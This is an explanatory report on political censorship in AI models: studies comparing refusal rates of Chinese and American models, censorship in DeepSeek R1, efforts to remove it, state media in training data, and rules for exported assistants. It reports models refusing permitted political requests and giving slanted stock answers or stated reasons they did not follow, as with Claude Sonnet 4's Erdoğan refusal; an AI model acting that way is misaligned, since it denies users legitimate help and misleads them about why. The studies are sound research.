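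The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two groups were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain the gap. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rule, refused least often. This is consistent with the rule having increased censorship, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown causation.

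To test whether a model that refuses many political questions is simply cautious, Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026). They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused in English.

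| Setting of the request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi provided a plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request for Chinese cities, a difference that general caution cannot explain.

The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to mobilize people in support of a government, compared with 42% of requests to criticize one without organizing anybody. Earlier research on Chinese social media had similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

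When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models more often evaded requests without openly refusing them, for example by directing the user to official channels. These replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A test that counts only refusals would miss much of the censorship in Chinese.

Newer models differ widely in how they handle claims critical of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on such claims and on benign ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests but only 18% of the China-critical ones, while compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points for ten of the models.

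### The official service and the downloaded model

A Chinese company can censor a model through training or with a filter on its own servers, and DeepSeek has done both. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers sent 646 sensitive topics in Mandarin to DeepSeek's official service in early 2025. For some of them, the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Another company that runs the model's weights on its own servers can leave out the filter.

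A copy of DeepSeek's R1 model run locally would still have the trained censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found censorship in the version distributed for local use as well as in the online chatbot. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after removing any that three American models flagged as unsafe. Because they kept only prompts that triggered censorship, the total reflects how many subjects the censorship covers, not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

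R1 openly refused in less than 3% of its censored replies. The rest were stock statements favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. A user who doesn't know the subject could easily take this for an ordinary answer.

The censorship seems to come from the training that turned Alibaba's models into assistants, rather than from the text they first learned from. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after that training. The two versions differed sharply on politically sensitive Chinese topics, while a pair of American models showed no such difference.

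Chinese models rarely refuse ordinary office work, but their refusals are hard to predict. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer financial questions, or 0.08%. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi's own service also refused six questions about the Japanese company Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

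### Can a Western company remove the censorship?

The American search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 models to answer the questions they had avoided, and released the results as R1-1776. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter version and found it largely free of the censorship. But refusals that matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions reappeared in a compressed copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. People often compress models to run them cheaply, so a developer has to test the compressed copy as well.

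Other groups have had some success in removing political refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of R1 that answer political questions and keep most of the original's abilities. Removing these refusals need not weaken the protective ones either, since the method in *Refusal Steering* (2025) reduced political refusals in a Qwen3 model while preserving 99% of its performance on a safety test.

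Much less is known about whether censorship survives fine-tuning by someone who isn't trying to remove it. It did in the Ugandan chatbot that echoed Beijing's line after local adaptation. Fine-tuning can also introduce censorship. DeepSeek made the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by fine-tuning a Llama model from the American company Meta for reasoning. Rager and colleagues found that this version refused to criticize the Chinese Communist Party, while the original Llama model had a quite different set of forbidden topics. Buyers therefore cannot infer from the original model's nationality whether a fine-tuned version is censored.

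### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The Oversight Board is an independent body that makes binding decisions about content on Meta's platforms. Meta's money funds it through a trust, but the company had no role in the research. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares their answers about two groups of countries:

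- **Restrictive:** Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticizing the authorities.
- **Permissive:** Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

For each country, the researchers chose a high office, a named leader, an institution and the government as a whole. They used seven prompts, five times each. That made 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable response. Up to 4,000 asked for political criticism, either a flyer for a protest or a satirical limerick.

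All prompts were in English and came from an Australian internet address, while the models ran mainly on American servers. The researchers switched off the cloud providers' optional filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The average conceals large differences:

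| Model | Refused, restrictive countries | Refused, permissive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 65% of requests about the restrictive countries and 45% of those about the permissive ones.

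Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king. In one refusal concerning Turkey's President Erdoğan, it cited a rule against targeting any political figure, "regardless of country". The Trump and Charles flyers show that it followed no such rule, but a user who saw only that refusal could not have known this.

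The difference between the two groups of countries was specific to political criticism. For both groups, the models refused 41% of requests for an opinion on a government. They refused more than 90% of requests involving violence, with similar rates for the two groups.

With only ten countries, the size of the effect is uncertain. The Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries, but the data are consistent with anything from about 3 to 27 times. The companies have also released newer models since then, though Liu and colleagues tested a more recent group of American models and still found more refusals when a request concerned China.

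### Law, or caution about the user?

The Oversight Board does not know why the models behaved this way. The main possible causes are legal policy, caution about users' safety and the training data. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor thinks inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects, even without deliberate censorship.

Some refusals cited the law. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the Thai king, for example, it mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. But the reason stated in a refusal is not reliable evidence of its cause, and a general policy of following local speech laws fits the results poorly. Google would presumably apply such a policy to both its models, yet Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every requested flyer against Erdoğan, although Turkey enforces its laws against such criticism.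 Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which strongly protects free speech, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive countries.

Caution about users' safety fits the evidence better. Nearly all the models that refused any requests refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and handing out a flyer in public is riskier than writing a limerick. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries.

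The flyer request may have encouraged this caution because it began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably assume that the user was in Bangkok and might go to prison. The Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to criticize China or Saudi Arabia, but its prompt did not describe a protest in Australia. Repeating the test with a protest in Brisbane would help separate concern for the user from deference to foreign law.

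Even well-meant caution can help a repressive government. If models refuse to help critics because those critics could be imprisoned, harsher punishments will leave them with less help, even when they understand the danger and have decided to protest anyway.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models through what its state media publishes, because developers collect much of their training text from the open web. This requires no agreement with the developer. By contrast, the UAE needed OpenAI's cooperation to get its political line into its own version of ChatGPT, as it reportedly hoped to do.

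In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process for China. They compared about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer can't remove the material just by blocking official sources.

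They then trained a Llama 2 model further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The effect was weaker in languages that share little of their writing system with Chinese.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries, models tended to favour a government more in its national language where the press was less free. Other differences between languages could contribute to this pattern, and companies do not disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues rely on their six studies taken together.

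The supply of independent text is also shrinking. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined pages from state-owned and public media in large web collections. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in English in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent outlets had begun to block the programs that collect training text. State-owned and public media together made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, but their share is far higher in some smaller languages. It reaches 17.8% in Uyghur, where more than half of that comes from government-controlled outlets and developers who need more text have few alternatives.

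The same media can affect an assistant that searches for sources while it answers. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult, the models' answers on territorial disputes shifted towards that country's claims. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined which domestic outlets AI systems cited to users in a country. State-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations for questions in the national language and 6.0% for questions in English.

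Developers can filter out some of this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data, partly because Russian law suppresses competing views on some topics. They had to decide which topics and sources to distrust, and users have to accept that judgement.

State media explains the Oversight Board's results less well. The Board tested refusals in English, while the research on state media is mostly about favourable answers in national languages. Llama 4 Maverick also never recommended supporting a restrictive government when it gave an opinion, though it often refused to write a flyer against one.

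### Do restrictive norms last longer than protective ones?

The evidence does not show that they do, because researchers have tested protective refusals and political censorship differently. To test protective refusals, they have fine-tuned models on harmless material and counted how many harmful requests the models then answered. To test political censorship, they have mostly used unaltered models or versions that somebody had tried to uncensor. Deliberate retraining can remove most of either behavior.

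Slanted answers may survive fine-tuning better than refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, and it may weaken political refusals in the same way. A stock answer about Taiwan does not depend on refusing, and training the model on farming advice in Luganda gives it no new information about Taiwan. Nearly all of R1's censored replies were slanted answers of this type. An updated version of R1 resisted jailbreaks poorly in the US government's tests, so the model's political restrictions may have been stronger than its safety limits from the start.

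A direct comparison would take fairly few resources. Researchers could fine-tune one Chinese model on the same harmless material in several languages, then compare its answers to harmful requests and to political questions before and after. They would have to count slanted and evasive answers as well as refusals, or they might conclude that the censorship had disappeared when only its form had changed.

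## Whose rules should an exported AI assistant follow?

A developer who removes a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen but keeps its refusal to explain bomb-making has decided that only some of the supplier's rules should apply after export. There are four main answers to what an assistant should follow in such cases: a human rights minimum that applies everywhere, the recipient state's law and culture, the individual user's choice, or the exporting state's values.

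These answers differ most on what an assistant may refuse to discuss. They differ less on whether anyone may use it to report people for their questions, but a supplier has much less technical control over reporting than over refusals.

### A human rights minimum

Freedom House researchers defend this answer in Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*. They think AI can sensibly reflect local culture, but that companies should never put localization ahead of human rights, especially when the customer has a record of digital repression. The minimum standard would come from treaties that most states have already joined. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, people have a right to seek and receive information. A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary for aims such as national security.

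Critics object that governments agree on the words "human rights" but not on their content. Chatham House, a British think tank, replies that there was no consensus on the content when the UN began drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights either. Agreement took worldwide consultation, negotiation and compromise, and there is no evidence that a new consensus on AI ethics would be easier to reach. That is a good reason not to start again, but it leaves open how a model should apply a right to a particular request, which researchers have only begun to study. Tech Policy Press' *Can AI Agents Be Aligned With Human Rights* describes a proof-of-concept experiment in turning the declaration into a training target.

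Cultural variety and human rights may conflict, though the evidence is thin. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) put questions from the World Values Survey to five models and compared the answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters from Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Models less aligned with Western values, such as BLOOM and Qwen, gave more varied answers but were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. The study covered only five models, all now old, and other differences between them could explain such a small gap.

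Governments also exempt their own military uses of AI from the minimum. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* notes that two UN resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and one by China, cover only non-military uses.

### The recipient state's law and culture

Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, argues that people's ideas of a good life are too diverse for one universal model. Several governments take a similar position. In 2025, a Thai state agency released a model it had trained to "understand Thai context and culture". Russia and Belarus announced a joint plan for AI built on "fundamental and traditional values".

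Some critics from recipient countries regard imported technology as domination. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane compares the spread of Western AI in Africa with colonialism. She argues that this technology brings in outsiders' ideas of what Africans need, holds back local products and leaves Africans dependent on foreign software. Her criticism applies when an assistant refuses a request in Nairobi under rules that a Californian company designed for American customers. Even if the company meant well, nobody in Nairobi had a say in those rules.

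The main objection is that a government may not represent its country's culture. Thai law punishes criticism of the monarchy, and the Freedom House researchers expect companies to build such restrictions into their AI if they give in to government pressure. Residents who would go to prison for criticizing a rule have had little say in it.

Defenders of local control can reply that a country's courts and parliament can change its law, while its people can't change a foreign company's policy. This reply is convincing for Jamaica, whose Supreme Court struck down an identity law, but not for a state whose courts never rule against the government. People can want both local control and a minimum standard of human rights. Brazilian civil society groups, for example, have urged their government to write rights safeguards into the country's AI rules.

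### The user's choice

One view is that an exported assistant should follow its user's choices, so adults in Bangkok and Boston should get the same answer unless they ask for different ones. OpenAI partly holds this view, since it counts people's freedom to choose how they use AI as part of democratic AI. The Oversight Board relies on human rights law instead, but it also considers users when it warns of "free speech infringements by proxy" that they can't easily detect.

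A related argument comes from consumer protection. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission asked in July for comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. He considers that concern speculative but regards the censorship found by the Oversight Board as real. In both cases, users would receive altered answers they did not choose.

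This answer works badly when a ministry chooses the assistant and residents have to use it. One person's choice can also harm another, as when a user asks for a profile of a neighbour's political views. Supporters can reply that users' choices should apply only above a minimum that protects other people, and that users should at least learn when something is missing so they can look elsewhere. But that minimum then has to come from one of the other answers.

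### The exporting state's values

In *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Matthew Rose argues that a country that builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI adopts American standards for privacy, security and accountability "by default". Rose heads government affairs at Snowflake, an American data company that could profit from such exports, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He thinks every supplier's system, including the Chinese systems in roughly 80 countries, carries assumptions about governance that outlast the contract, so no buyer can make a neutral choice.

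According to The News' *Freedom of expression shrinking dangerously*, Irene Khan used her final report to the UN Human Rights Council as special rapporteur on free expression to criticize the United States for using tariffs and sanctions to discourage other states from regulating American AI companies. Trade penalties for rejecting American rules would weaken one possible defense of Rose's position, that buyers remain free to choose another vendor.

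Older exports also give little evidence that safety and rights norms travel with technology by default, since equipment for lawful interception arrived without the court orders that limited its use in the exporting country.

### A ministry's two demands

Suppose an interior ministry wants an assistant for its public website. The ministry requires the assistant not to discuss an opposition party that the government banned last year, and to flag any user who asks about the party.

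| Whose rules? | May it refuse to discuss the party? | May it flag users who ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights minimum | Only within narrow limits, such as refusing to help with violence | No, not for a mere question |
| Recipient state's law and culture | Yes, if the law forbids discussion | Yes, if the law authorizes it |
| User's choice | Only if the user wants that | Only if the user freely agrees |
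| Exporting state's values | Depends on the exporter | Depends on the exporter |

A human rights minimum would let the ministry restrict its assistant to passports and permits, because an assistant that discusses no political parties doesn't single one out. It would not let the assistant discuss every party except a banned one and refuse even to explain why the government banned it.

The recipient's own law may not support the ministry either. The law may ban a party without banning discussion of it, and a party that won a quarter of the vote is part of the country's culture. Flagging might also need a warrant, as interception does under Ugandan law. Someone who consistently follows local law could therefore reject both demands.

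If flagging depends on the user's choice, a consent box would not be enough when people need the website to renew a permit.

A Chinese supplier would recognize the refusal from its own country's rules. An American supplier could look to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which forbids US national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. If the same rule applied to exports, it would forbid the refusal but might still permit the flagging, because the ministry's own law could make that surveillance lawful.

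Fewer people defend flagging users than refusing to answer them, because flagging does more harm. A user who is refused an answer can look for it elsewhere, but a flagged user may end up on a police list without knowing it. Flagging can also deter people from asking at all. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur report* summarizes an April 2026 UN report that describes how surveillance undermines freedom of assembly and association as well as privacy and speech. Former party members who know that the website reports questions may avoid using it, and may also avoid each other.

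A supplier thus has firmer grounds to prohibit flagging everywhere than to insist that its assistant discuss every party. But it has less power over flagging than over refusals. It can decline to train the refusal into the model, and it can test whether the refusal is there. The ministry can flag people without using the model, because its website receives every question first and can simply search for the party's name. The prohibition would therefore have to be in a contract or a law, and somebody would have to inspect the ministry's server.

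### Which American values?

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court over limits on the use of AI. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, the Department of War (2026) ordered that its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 27 February to drop them as well.

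Anthropic's chief executive refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also considered current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

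Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. There is also a democratic argument for this position, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

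Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

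The most useful evidence for exports is in the August ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It describes Anthropic's limit as "purely contractual". The company couldn't enforce it technically or see directly how the department used the model. The government's version of Claude included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The department rejected the limit even though Anthropic could barely police it.

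The White House memorandum of June 2026 extends that position to all national security agencies. These agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. As a buyer, the United States rejects the kind of control that American suppliers have over foreign customers. Its rule covers only national security systems, but a foreign interior ministry could make the same argument.

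That ministry would face very different limits under the two American positions. A contract for "any lawful use" would allow both the refusal and the flagging if local law did. Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance would rule out large-scale flagging if Anthropic applied it to every country's residents. But the disputed clause protected only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms have more restrictions than its terms for the department.

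### Six proposals to make safeguards hold

Whichever answer a supplier adopts, it needs a way to make the ministry comply. The last column of the table is a judgement, since no study seems to have measured how many buyers such conditions deter.

| Proposal | Limit it mainly strengthens | Who would check | Push towards less strict suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights due diligence | Supplier-held | The supplier, or a regulator if the law requires it | Small if competitors have to do it too |
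| Supplier-operated servers | Supplier-held | The supplier | Large for governments that fear a cut-off |
| Export controls on models | Supplier-held | Licensing authorities | Large where an open-weight model is good enough |
| Conditions on export finance | Supplier-held and local | The lender | Moderate, depending on rival loans |
| Published country-specific changes | Local | Journalists, courts, opposition parties | Small, except for buyers that want secrecy |
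| Independent testing of deployed versions | Built-in | A regulator or outside laboratory | Moderate, since tests can embarrass the buyer |

**Due diligence** means that a company investigates how a product could harm people and acts on what it finds. *AI chatbots might spread gov't curbs on online speech* quotes the Oversight Board's warning that developers who skip it could spread illegitimate speech restrictions around the world. A supplier that consulted former members of the banned party would soon hear about the danger of flagging and could prohibit it in the contract. But a company that assesses itself has a reason to find few problems. Even the spyware maker NSO publishes reports on its human rights programme. A legal duty would be stronger, especially if outsiders could sue over a missing assessment, as the Katiba Institute did in Kenya.

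**Supplier-operated servers** let a company revoke access. The think tank IFP recommended that the US exports programme include, and ideally prioritize, cloud services run by American companies. Providers could then verify customers and record basic usage patterns, whereas a company that sells chips outright can no longer see or control how they are used. IFP is mainly concerned with misuse that threatens US security and with chips reaching China, and basic usage patterns would not reveal a list of flagged users. To reassure foreign governments, IFP also suggests confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during processing. This would make it even harder for the supplier to notice misuse.

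IFP acknowledges that most countries want American technology without depending on America. The US government gave them another reason for caution in 2026 when it restricted Anthropic's most advanced models, although it later lifted the controls. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes the obvious alternative, Chinese open-weight models that are cheaper to deploy.

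**Export controls** on models would cover few assistants under current rules. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, explains that software generally needs a licence in three situations:

- a control list names it
- the developer specially designed or modified it for an item on the list
- it is going to a weapons of mass destruction programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo

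A ministry's general-purpose assistant would normally fit none of them. Software in the public domain is generally exempt, and this exemption probably covers most open-weight models. Authorities also struggle to detect transfers of models because nothing physical crosses a border. With a hosted assistant, the model may never leave the supplier's servers. SIPRI suggests extending the controls to high-risk buyers who might use a model for grave human rights violations, much as the EU's dual-use rules already do for surveillance products. This could stop the sale of a specialized tool for finding dissidents, but it couldn't stop a buyer from downloading a general model that can do the same work.

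**Export finance** lets a government offer loans to buyers that accept its conditions and withhold them from buyers that don't. A lender could require a working data protection regulator before the first payment and an inspection of the ministry's server before each later one. The World Bank had similar leverage over Ethiopia's identity programme. This leverage ends once the lender has made the last payment, however, and rich buyers don't need the loan. The funds are also small compared with private investment in AI. IFP estimates that the two main American agencies can provide about $305 billion over six years for projects of every kind, or roughly $51 billion a year. The largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. China also offers finance with its systems, so a government that dislikes the conditions can seek a Chinese loan instead.

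**Publishing country-specific changes** would help people inside the recipient state. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board has called on AI companies to be more transparent. A supplier could keep a public register of the topics it restricts in each country, who asked for each restriction, and whether it works through instructions, a filter or fine-tuning. A journalist or an opposition lawyer could then see all the listed restrictions together, whereas OpenAI's promised notices inform one user about one answer. In Costa Rica, legislators and prosecutors could stop a data decree because the president had published it. But a register would list only changes the supplier knows about, so it might miss a filter or flagging program that the ministry runs itself.

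**Independent testing** can find some of those hidden changes. IFP proposes giving foreign governments toolkits to evaluate American models. That would help protect a ministry from its supplier, but it wouldn't protect residents from changes made by the ministry. To check for those, an outside laboratory could ask the version on the ministry's website about both the banned party and a legal one, and compare the answers. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, by Raman, Chabot and Popken, offers a framework for such tests that draws on the UN's principles for business and human rights.

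An inspector can't tell whether the assistant flags users by asking it questions, because it may answer a flagged user the same way it answers anyone else. The inspector would have to examine the ministry's server to find out where users' questions go. The ministry can refuse, so the contract should allow the supplier to end the service if it does. Paragon says it ended its Italian contract on similar grounds. If the ministry runs an open-weight model, the supplier has no service to end, and only a local court or regulator can order the inspection.
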